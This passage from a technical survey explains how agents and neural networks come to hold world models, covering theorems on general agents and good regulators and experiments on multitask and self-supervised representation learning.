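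Agents normally train their output weights too, which can change the result. When Lyle and Rowland trained these weights in a small simulated environment with four rooms, one feature first resembled a smooth pattern from their theory but later settled into a jagged one. An agent with random-reward tasks generally did well in Atari games where rewards were rare, most notably Montezuma's Revenge.

### One agent on 200 tasks

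In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one agent, MR.Q, on 200 simulated tasks, including locomotion, handling objects, navigation and arcade games. An encoder turns each observation and a written task instruction into a representation. The agent then makes auxiliary predictions from this representation and its chosen action: the next representation, the reward and whether the episode will end. MR.Q uses these predictions only to train the encoder, not to plan.

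The researchers compared MR.Q with Newt, an agent that learns a similar predictive model but also uses it to plan. After 2 million steps on the 200 tasks, MR.Q had an average normalised score of 0.11 and Newt had 0.08, although their final scores were similar. To test transfer, the researchers further trained copies of both agents, taken after 10 million steps, on 28 new tasks, one at a time. Before this extra training, MR.Q scored 0.13 on the new tasks and Newt 0.09. After 200,000 steps of it, the scores were 0.62 and 0.55, and MR.Q was ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks.

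Both agents had learned by prediction on the same broad set of tasks, so comparing them does not show how much either prediction or breadth contributed to transfer. The low scores before further training also suggest that the original representation and policy were far from enough for the new tasks. Most of the final performance came from the extra training, which could have built new features.

A smaller experiment came closer to isolating the encoder's effect by comparing MR.Q with a version that had no encoder and received the raw observation and instruction directly. On a group of 12 tasks, it took 89 directions to account for 95% of the variation in MR.Q's representation, compared with 21 for the version without the encoder. On a group of six tasks, the figures were 66 and 15. Removing the encoder changed both the network's design and its training objective.

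A representation can vary in more directions and still depend just as much on the task. In a two-dimensional plot, MR.Q's representations formed distinct clusters for different tasks. Differences in the observations could account for some of this separation, but the encoder also receives the instruction, so it could encode the same scene differently depending on what the agent is supposed to do.

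### A map from a single goal

Reward alone can sometimes produce a representation that is useful beyond the original task. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received only the target's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start, with no camera or touch sensor. They were rewarded for getting closer to the target and for reaching it, and they had no auxiliary tasks.

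In houses that were new to them, the agents reached the target 95.1% of the time. They scored 62.9 for efficiency, on a scale where 100 means taking the shortest path every time and failures count as zero. To find out what the agents' memories contained, the researchers gave an agent's final memory to a second agent, which they had trained to use it, and sent the second agent on the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0, often by cutting out detours or crossing areas that the first agent had never visited. The memory was equally useful for the return journey. Second agents with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network on the same path, scored about 13 points lower. This difference measures the memory's contribution better than the gap between the first and second agents' scores.

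The researchers also trained a separate network to draw the floor plan from the agent's memory. The overlap between the predicted and true open areas averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network. The agent had kept mainly what helped it reach the target, and positions on detours that looped back on themselves were harder to recover from its memory than other past positions.

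"Reach the target" covers many goals, because the target could be anywhere in any of hundreds of training houses. Each target gives a different value function over the same floor plan, so horizontal position alone, which was enough on the grid, would not be enough here. Theorems showing that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model rely on a similar variety of goals.

The map depended on what the agent already knew and could sense, as well as on the variety of its targets. When Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents memorised the shortest paths. They always succeeded in that house and always failed in new ones. A blind agent in an unfamiliar house has no memorised paths to follow and can locate walls only by bumping into them, so it has to remember where they were.

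The evidence was mixed on whether agents with a depth camera, which can see nearby walls when they need to, keep a map in memory. A trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than an untrained network's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gave equal weight to open and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). The sighted agents might still store a sparser kind of map, such as a network of connected places, which this test would not detect.

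## Theorems on when many goals force a full model of the world

The blind navigation agents developed a map because their target could be anywhere. Several theorems formalize this kind of reasoning by showing what information about its environment an agent must contain if it does well on a varied set of goals.

### The Good Regulator theorem and its repair

A regulator keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", but their proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. It assumes that the regulator sees the system's exact state and must make the outcome as predictable as possible. It shows that the best regulator, if it has no needless randomness, always responds to a given state in the same way. By this standard, a device that copies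 its input to its output counts as a model, as Wentworth objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). Li and colleagues add that real systems are very unlikely to meet the theorem's premises.

Wentworth's repair changes the order of events. An agent receives data X about a system in an unknown state S. It stores a summary M of the data and loses access to the rest. Only then does it learn which game it has to play. It chooses an action using M alone, and its payoff depends on the game, the action and S. The theorem has four conditions:

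- The agent plays every game optimally, so its expected payoff is as high as possible.
- The data arrives before the choice of game, so the agent has to store information in between.
- Storage is costly, so the agent keeps as little as optimal play allows.
- Whenever two possible observations give different posteriors, at least one game has different best actions for them.

A posterior is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the possible states S after an observation. Under these conditions, M and the posterior determine each other.

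If two observations give the same posterior, every game has the same best action after both, so storing a difference between them would be wasteful, which the third condition rules out. If they give different posteriors, some game requires different actions. The agent might have to play that game with only M to go on, so M must differ too. M therefore has exactly one value for each posterior. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best strategy is unique, and sketches how a penalty on storage would settle ties. The theorem doesn't specify the encoding, so M could be any code with one symbol for each posterior.

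For example, suppose a test on a pump has two possible results. After result A, the probability that the pump is faulty is 0.6, and after result B it is 0.7. In the first game, the agent can pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the pump is faulty. Buying is best after either result, so an agent that plays only this game can merge A and B. In the second game, the ticket costs 65 cents. Buying gains 5 cents on average after B and loses 5 cents on average after A, so an agent that might face this game has to keep the results apart. If the two results are equally common, an agent that merged them would break even at best, while one that kept them apart would gain an average of 2.5 cents per game.

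### What makes a set of games rich enough

Adding more games doesn't necessarily force the agent to distinguish the two results. If the ticket cost 10, 20 or 55 cents, buying would be best after either result, so the agent could still merge them. Only a price between 60 and 70 cents makes the best choice depend on the result. Similarly, in the value equivalence example, a thousand functions of the column left the row unconstrained. Games can force the agent to keep a feature only if their payoffs depend on it. No ticket's payout depends on the pump's colour, so the smallest sufficient summary leaves the colour out.

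Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, worked out how precisely a set of bets reveals a probability. In each test, the agent chooses between betting on an event with probability p and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, which has the same role as the ticket price. The estimate of p is the share of tests in which the agent bets on the event. With K evenly spaced values of λ, the average squared error is at most

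2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where δ̄ is the average fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses.

With ten values of λ, from 0.05 to 0.95, a perfect agent bets on the event six times if p is 0.6 and seven times if it is 0.7, so both estimates are exactly right. With the single value 0.5, it bets on the event in both cases, so both estimates are 1. If an imperfect agent loses an average of 1% of the best possible success rate, the bound with ten values is 0.0225. This allows a typical error of 0.15, which is too large to tell 0.6 from 0.7.

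Nayebi's results don't assume that the agent acts perfectly, and most don't assume a penalty for using memory. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and the agent's memory is the same after both. If it always bets that the event will happen, it loses nothing after the first history. After the second, it wins 20% of the time, while the opposite bet would win 80% of the time, so its loss is 75%. Its average loss across the two histories is 37.5%, and no other way of betting would reduce it. An agent with a lower average loss must remember which history occurred.

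But without a storage cost, an agent can also remember irrelevant details. To prove that two agents have equivalent memories, Nayebi has to assume that neither stores more than it needs and that both do almost perfectly on the same family of tests. Agents with different goals have different tests, so the result covers them only if those tests require them to make the same distinctions.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

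In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that act over many steps. The environment has finitely many states and its rules never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. A world model here is an estimate P̂ of this probability for every combination of s, a and s′.

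A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. The simplest goals are to take some action or reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in order, and may offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

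Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 101. Greater depth can make up for frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, has the same bound of about 0.07 at depth n = 901.

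The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability P on each push. The robot achieves its goal if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most k times in N pushes, or if it first raises its right arm and the door then opens more than k times. The first move commits the robot to one alternative. After that it can only make the pushes, so the better first move depends only on P.

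The better choice is "more than k" when k is small, and it switches to "at most k" when k is close to the expected number of openings. Dividing the value of k at the switch by N gives the estimate of P. For example, if P is 0.6 and N is 5, the door opens more than twice with probability 0.68 and more than three times with probability 0.34, so a perfect agent switches at k = 3 and the estimate is 3/5. An imperfect agent might switch slightly early or late, and the bound allows for this. Each push takes two subgoals and the first move takes one, so a depth of 11 means 5 pushes and a depth of 101 means 50.

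The value of k works like the ticket price, and a full model needs a series of goals with different values of k for every transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 values of k for each, there are 100,000 goals, a tiny fraction of all the goals of that depth.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) showed that simpler goals are enough. In each goal, the agent chooses between aiming for r successes in r tries and s failures in s tries. For the goal "three successes or one failure", one failure is more likely if P is 0.6 (0.40 against 0.22), but three successes are more likely if P is 0.7 (0.34 against 0.30). This goal therefore separates the two probabilities, which the bet at even odds could not do.

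### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of a myopic agent, which pursues only goals for the next step, may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. For example, it would push the door with its right arm whether the right and left arms had success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or of 0.2 and 0.1.

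The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good, so any pattern of choices is optimal whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the choices can't rule out such an environment, so they can't narrow down any single probability. A myopic agent could still have a detailed model, but the theorem shows that its success doesn't require one.

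### Hidden states and random choices

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, the proof works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about how it models the world.

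The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals in the proof require no navigation and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required tries, so the only decision that matters is its opening bet on how many will succeed. To bet well, it needs information about P, but it doesn't need to know where it is. It may even achieve a goal without receiving any sign of it.

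Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, whether such goals are met doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a perfect agent doesn't need to know them. Nayebi's tests for hidden states also refer only to observations, and they recover the probabilities of future observations after given actions but not the hidden rules that produce them.

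### What the goals leave out

The choice of goals limits what the theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees about the robot on the five-by-five grid. The grid's columns form a small environment of their own. If every goal concerns the column, the theorem applies to that environment and guarantees a model of it, but not of the rows, however deep the goals are.

An agent's choices can also fail to reveal that a rare event is possible. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.01. The chance that it never opens in 50 pushes is about 61%, so "at most k" is the better choice for every k, including zero. A perfect agent would make the same choices if the door could never open. This is consistent with the formula, which at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of about 0.015, more than the probability itself.

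If a state consists of two variables that are correlated at each moment, even exact transition probabilities generally don't determine which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore be optimal for all the goals they consider without knowing this.

The assumption about failure rates is also demanding, because it covers every goal up to the given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, considered agents that are less than optimal and choose each action from the current state and goal alone. They proved that no failure rate below 1 can hold for such an agent at every depth. They replaced the overall guarantee with one for each transition. If an agent has a failure rate δ below one half on a suitable set of goals that test a single transition, the error for that transition is at most

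1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.04. Most of that comes from the second term, which does not shrink as n grows. Failures on other goals do not affect the bound. An agent that shops online might have an accurate model of logging in and paying, and a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. A practical drawback of the certification procedure is that it checks the agent's choices against the true probability, which the user must already know.

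Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents that broke the assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. At a depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the data, so the experiment tested whether the method could recover an existing model, not whether an agent without an explicit model would develop one.

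*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses this second question with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The researchers trained agents without an explicit model to move the arm's fingertip to one of just four positions. They then recovered an accurate model of the arm's motion from the agents' Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward for each action in each state. A policy trained inside the recovered model did almost as well as possible on all three test tasks. Agents that earned more reward also tended to contain more accurate models. Four goals may be enough because the arm's joint angles and speeds all affect whether it will reach a given position. Q-values also contain more information than choices alone.

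### Information without an explicit model

Recovering an agent's model of the world from its choices requires knowing its goal because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a model and a goal. A robot that avoids a corridor might have a model in which the corridor is blocked, or a goal that penalises going there.

Even with the goal known, Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. An agent could consist of a table with a stored answer for each of the 100,000 either-or goals. The answers together would determine every transition probability to within the bound, but no entry in the table would be a probability. When the agent received a goal, it would look up one entry, so a probe of its activity at that moment would find only that answer. A real network's limited capacity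 makes a shared model more plausible than a huge table, but the theorem doesn't assume limited capacity.

When the agent learns its goal also matters. Wentworth's agent stores its summary before it learns which game it will play, so the summary can't depend on the game. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent has its goal from the start, so it could represent the same scene differently for each goal, as MR.Q could.

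*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that every good regulator has a model, even without requiring varied goals, but the model may be trivial. The paper calls an agent a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it while regulation continues, and treat that list as the agent's belief about the environment. The paper proves that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

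A doorstop qualifies as a good regulator under this definition. It has only one internal state, so the observer always attributes to it the belief that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes as clues rule out suspects. They also stress that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent and what its task is. Wentworth's theorem doesn't apply to the doorstop because it has one fixed task and never has to store information for a game that is revealed later.

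## What happens when networks are trained on several tasks at once

The theorems about general agents show what an agent must know if it succeeds at many goals. They don't show how an ordinary network trained on several tasks at once will represent that knowledge, or whether networks trained on different tasks will represent it similarly.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave a reason to expect networks trained on many tasks to develop similar representations. Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations are good enough for a larger number of tasks, so a network trained on more tasks has fewer possible solutions. They limit the argument to systems that have to do well at many tasks, because a system with a single purpose might do best with a shortcut that has little to do with reality.

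### The counting argument

Cao and Yamins had already called this idea the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021): the harder the task, the smaller the set of networks that can do it. They count task A as harder than task B if every network that solves A also solves B. For example, many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories.

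Under this definition the principle is a tautology, as Cao and Yamins acknowledge. If S₁ is the set of networks that solve task 1 and S₂ the set that solve task 2, the networks that solve both are the overlap S₁ ∩ S₂, which can't be larger than either set. Adding a task therefore shrinks the set of solutions or leaves it unchanged, as adding a policy or a function did for value-equivalent models.

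The tautology applies only when one list of tasks contains the other, so three easy tasks may leave more solutions than one different, hard task. It also doesn't cover the comparison between a network trained on tasks 1 and 2 and a network trained on tasks 3 and 4, which is the one that matters for whether systems with different goals share concepts. The tasks also constrain only what they depend on, as in the grid example.

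Even when there are fewer solutions, they may still differ from one another. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, notes that a few very different solutions leave more freedom than many nearly identical ones. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks trained with identical settings solved the same task in qualitatively different ways, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same kind of variety.

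Networks can also converge on the same solution for reasons unrelated to the number of tasks. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), training favours simple solutions so strongly that networks can all end up with effectively the same minimal one, even though others would work. Convergence therefore does not prove that the tasks allowed only one solution.

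Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, derived conditions under which two solutions must match. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of units the layer needs to solve it. Suppose two networks have the same activity at this layer and the next, up to a linear transformation and a constant shift. Then at least m of the layer's units in the first network must each match a single unit in the second, apart from scale. If a task needs 60 units, every unit in a layer of 60 must have a match, but only a tenth of the units in a layer of 600 are guaranteed one.

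A further theorem shows that if networks match at the last layer, their earlier layers also match, with vanishingly rare exceptions. It applies only to minimal networks, which have no redundant units, and Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work whether real networks and brains are close to minimal. Networks would normally match at the last layer because they solve the same task, so the theorem doesn't cover networks with different tasks.

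### Seven kinds of question about one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, compared networks whose tasks did not overlap. The world in this experiment is a flat map of 5,075 real cities. The networks never receive the coordinates. They see a random ID number for each city and learn to predict, character by character, short strings that contain a geometric question and its answer. There are seven tasks:

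- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the outline of a group of others
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

Park first trained small six-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on one task each. All of them except the crossing network learned their task, and a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from their activity. This is expected because every task depends on where the cities are. Distances alone, for example, determine the whole map except for its position, its rotation and whether it is flipped, and a linear probe can correct for those differences.

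The representations still had very different shapes. In plots of the directions with the most variation, the cities formed threads after training on distance, a smooth sheet after training on angles, separate fragments after training on compass directions, and a diffuse cloud after training on the inside task. The networks retained the same information about position but differed in emphasis. CKA varied considerably even between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, and the distance networks were the least similar to the rest.

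Training on two or three tasks made the networks' representations more alike, even when the networks had no task in common. Average CKA between networks with no shared tasks levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. The random starting point also made less difference than it did with single-task training. Better performance can't explain the change, since the single-task networks in this comparison were already accurate. Longer training can't explain it either, since every network saw 42 million examples. However, each task came with a million distinct questions, so networks with more tasks also saw more distinct questions, each repeated fewer times. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of varied tasks from the effect of varied data.

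Park calls the result partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, because all the networks had the same design. The choice of tasks is another reason for caution, because every task depended on both coordinates of the same map, even though the task sets did not overlap. A network trained only on questions about longitude would not need to encode latitude, however many kinds of question it learned to answer. The experiment therefore shows convergence between networks whose tasks require the same information.

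A network trained on the crossing task alone never did much better than guessing, but it could learn the task when trained on any one of the others as well. The number of solutions can't explain this. Every network that solves both crossing and distance also solves crossing, so crossing alone has at least as many solutions. Park suggests that the network first builds a map by learning the other task, and can then use that map to work out crossings. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation in its activity showed a recognisable map of the world without any probe.

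### How yes-or-no tasks locate a point

Much cruder tasks can have a similar effect. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) used inputs with five underlying quantities, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry. A separate network first scrambled these into a code with nearly 200 dimensions. Each task had a random flat boundary in the space of the five quantities, and the main network had to decide which side an input was on.

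With one task, the representation just before the output collapsed onto a single line, much as a classifier's features do in neural collapse. With two tasks, it spread out over a plane. With ten, it contained all five quantities in a form that Johnston and Fusi call abstract, meaning that a rule learned in one context carries over to others. For example, a classifier trained to separate red berries from blue ones of one shape also works on other shapes. To measure this, they fitted a classifier for a new task on one half of the space and tested it on the other half. It was right over 90% of the time once the network had trained on eight tasks. In a stricter test, a linear probe had to predict a quantity's exact value in the unseen half. Its r², which is 1 for perfect prediction, passed 0.8 with nine tasks.

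The network could have kept the scrambled code, since a linear classifier could already use it to solve any of these tasks. But training strengthens whatever activity reduces the error, and the answers to P tasks of this kind vary in only about P main directions, up to about five.

The tasks need to share this structure. Johnston and Fusi also tried tasks that cut the space into boxes and assigned each box a random label. The answer to one such task gives little information about the answer to another, and networks trained only on these tasks did not recover the five quantities. But when the training set also included 15 flat-boundary tasks, the representation stayed strongly abstract even with more than 45 random-box tasks.

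Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that flat boundaries can force a network to represent the underlying quantities. Their network receives t noisy measurements of a point x with D coordinates, possibly after a fixed distortion that keeps different points distinct. For each task i, it outputs the probability that cᵢ·x > bᵢ, where the D numbers in cᵢ set the boundary's direction and bᵢ sets its position. The theorem assumes that these probabilities are the best possible and that no value of x is more likely than another in advance.

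The best estimate of x is then the average μ of the undistorted measurements. If each measurement has a noise level of σ, the average has an uncertainty of σ/√t in every direction. Let kᵢ be the distance from μ to the boundary, counted as negative if μ is on the "no" side. The correct probability is

Yᵢ = Φ(kᵢ√t/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Inverting the formula gives kᵢ = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Yᵢ), so each probability reveals how far μ is from one boundary. The distances to D boundaries with independent directions are enough to locate μ, much as distances to several cell towers locate a phone. Since the network computes the probabilities from its internal state, that state must contain μ.

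For example, four measurements with σ = 0.2 give an uncertainty of 0.1. If the two tasks are x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0 and the network outputs 0.84 and 0.98, μ is past the first boundary by about one times the uncertainty and past the second by about two times, which puts it at roughly (0.1, 0.2). The first output alone would give no information about x₂.

The proof depends on noise, because with perfect measurements every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the boundary a point is on, not how far it is from the boundary. The proof also explains why a linear probe can find μ. Networks usually turn weighted sums of their activity into probabilities with an S-shaped function much like Φ. The distances are then nearly proportional to those weighted sums, so μ is nearly a linear function of the activity.

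The proof recovers μ from the outputs, so μ would probably not count as a world model under Li and colleagues' strict definition.

In simulations with two coordinates and 24 tasks, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear probe on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r² was 0.96, close to 0.976, the maximum possible given the noise. With more coordinates, the probe did poorly on this test when there were fewer tasks than coordinates. When there were at least as many tasks as coordinates, transformers did almost perfectly, and recurrent networks, which update a memory step by step, improved more gradually. A recurrent network trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional map. Adding more noise during training improved the map, even though it made the training tasks harder.

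### Why the tasks must share one internal state

In these experiments the network answers every task from the same internal state. Vafidis and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to do one task at a time, with an extra input specifying which one. One task was to decide which of two quantities was larger, and the other was to decide whether their sum was above zero. The network apparently kept only the difference between the quantities for the first task and only their sum for the second, in separate regions of its activity. A probe could not recover the two quantities, so the representation would not have supported a new task that needed both.

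One number is enough for each of these tasks, so a network that is cued which task to do can drop everything else. But a network that must give both answers from one state needs both the sum and the difference, which together determine the two quantities. Wentworth's agent is in a similar position when it has to store a summary before it learns which game it will play.

The number of separate representations also grows quickly. If each task can add, subtract or ignore each of D quantities, there are 3ᴰ combinations. Five quantities would require 243 separate structures, whereas a shared representation needs only five dimensions.

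When Johnston and Fusi gave a network feedback on only one task per example, without a cue, its representation still became abstract. This required more tasks than giving feedback on every task for each example. The number rose from 8 to 11 on their first test and from 9 to 14 on the stricter one.

A cue doesn't always split the representation, though. Each of Park's questions began with the name of the task, so the network could have encoded the cities differently for each task. But changing the name had a negligible effect on how the multi-task networks represented a city. One possible reason is that Park's network has to hold thousands of positions in its weights, and a separate copy for each task would take up much of its capacity. The network with two quantities receives them with every input, so sharing a representation saves it little capacity. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also gave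 MR.Q a task instruction, but its representations did cluster by task.

### Adding new cities to a shared map

If a network uses one map for all seven tasks, it should be able to use a new city learned through one task in the others. Park tested this by inventing 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, together called Atlantis, and adding them to the seven-task network through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The new examples were 100,000 questions of one kind, each with at least one Atlantis city. Park mixed in 20,000 of the original questions to prevent forgetting, and a few hundred of each kind to keep all seven tasks in use.

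After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities to a significant extent in all the other tasks. After fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Learning about Atlantis through one task tended to help more with another if networks trained separately on those two tasks had similar representations. These differences between tasks are surprising because the seven-task network had seemed to merge the tasks into one map.

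Park then fine-tuned networks on all 21 pairs of tasks. Some of these networks did worse than the better of the two networks fine-tuned on a single task from the pair, although one would expect them to do at least as well on every task. All the clearly harmful pairs included distance. Adding correct information about distances made the network worse at using the new cities in other tasks.

A possible reason is that a network whose fine-tuning includes distance stores the new cities away from the map it uses for the old ones. Park fitted a probe to the network's representations of 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distance than when it had not. Atlantis's position in the middle of the ocean does not explain these errors, because a network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately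 as any other city.

Park explains this by distinguishing forward from backward modularity. In the forward pass, a network computes an answer from the input, layer by layer. In the backward pass, the training procedure uses the error to work out how to change each weight. The seven-task network is modular in the forward pass, because different tasks use the same map of the cities. But the backward pass doesn't have to work through that map. Fine-tuning makes whatever changes reduce the current error fastest, and for distance questions those changes seem to bypass the shared map. Tasks can therefore share a representation even when the weight updates still depend on the objective.

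This mechanism is a hypothesis, and Park presents the link between dissimilar representations and poor generalisation as a correlation. Distance was also the only task with clearly dissimilar representations, so something else about distance questions might explain the poor generalisation.

### Which tasks help each other

Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes a network worse at another. Task grouping means choosing which tasks to train together to avoid this. The Atlantis results suggest training a small network on each task separately, then keeping apart the tasks whose representations differ most. Park proposes such differences as a warning sign, but tested them only on small networks in this artificial world. The distance task caused no comparable trouble in the original training, when the network learned all seven tasks together, so a grouping that works at one stage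 of training may not work at another.

Training on more tasks can also improve performance on the original ones. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a robot-control model on 5, 10 and then 19 tasks, with the same number of passes through each task's data. The average score on the original five tasks rose from 73.96% to 74.75% with the first five additions, which were harder or required several steps of reasoning, and to 83.75% with the next nine. The report attributes the improvement to the later tasks filling gaps in the original data, such as missing movements and ways of phrasing instructions.

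## How self-supervised vision training chooses what to ignore

All the networks in the last section learned from tasks that people had chosen. Self-supervised training instead makes its targets from the data itself, without human labels. *DIME* (2026) describes two main approaches in computer vision. One trains a network to represent altered copies of an image in the same way. The other hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. Both involve a design choice that affects which features the network keeps.

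### Matching altered copies

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, describe the steps of contrastive learning, a common method of the first kind:

1. Make two copies of a photograph and alter each at random, for example by cropping it, flipping it or shifting its colours.
2. Use an encoder to turn each copy into a representation, and a small extra network to turn each representation into a vector of length 1. Call these vectors q and k⁺.
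3. Do the same with other photographs to get many vectors k⁻.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss

−log [exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ))],

where the sum covers the other photographs and τ is a fixed temperature. This is the usual classification loss with every photograph as its own class, so the copies of a photograph converge much as the examples of a class do in neural collapse. The loss rewards the encoder for dropping whatever the alterations change, and for keeping whatever else distinguishes one photograph from another. Without the other photographs, the network could match the copies perfectly by giving every image the same representation. Some methods prevent this in other ways. In DINO, for example, the network learns to match the output of a second network, whose weights are a running average of its own.

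### Colour and rotation

Colour distortion is a standard alteration. Cars come in many colours, so ignoring colour should help a network to recognise them, but colour may be the main difference between two kinds of flower. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so without distortion a network could match them by colour and learn little about shape.

In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) trained networks with different colour alterations on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They then froze the features and fitted linear classifiers to recognise those categories and 102 kinds of flower.

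| Colour alterations in training | CIFAR-100 categories | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Random hue, saturation, brightness and contrast | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| The same, plus random conversion to greyscale (standard) | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Realistic changes of lighting | 47.3% | 42.8% |

Compared with no colour alterations, the standard set raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the general categories and lowered it by more than six on flowers. Nearly all the difference came from the greyscale conversion. When Zini and colleagues joined the features of the last two networks in the table, accuracy rose to 63.5% on the general categories and 51.7% on flowers, so each network made some information available that the other did not.

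How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring colour depends on what else is visible. With larger images and training on ImageNet, the standard alterations led to 93.2% accuracy on flowers, compared with 90.3% for the realistic lighting changes. Zini and colleagues suggest that colour adds little at high resolution because shape and texture are so informative.

Xiao and colleagues measured more directly what an alteration removes. They trained self-supervised networks on 100 ImageNet categories, with and without random quarter turns of the images, and then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' features to identify each image's orientation. Adding the turns cut the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Features from an ordinary supervised classifier scored 72.3%, so the self-supervised features were less general in this respect.

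Most of the drop remained (45.5%) when the researchers rotated both copies of a photograph by the same angle. The loss then no longer rewarded matching across angles, so the change in the training images may also have contributed to the drop.

The proposed remedy adds several output stages to one shared encoder. The first output is trained to ignore every alteration to an image. Each of the others is trained to ignore all but one, and to distinguish between copies of an image that differ in that one. The shared representation therefore has to keep information about all the properties that these outputs distinguish. With colour and rotation protected, accuracy on 1,010 species from a nature collection was 44.0%, compared with 36.2% for the standard method. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories was slightly lower, at 79.2% instead of 81.0%. The extra outputs work like auxiliary tasks and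 protect only the properties that the designer listed.

### What the alterations leave unchanged

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved which part of an image a method of this kind recovers. They treat an image as a function of two sets of properties: content c, which is the same in every altered copy, and style s, which may change. The encoder g minimises

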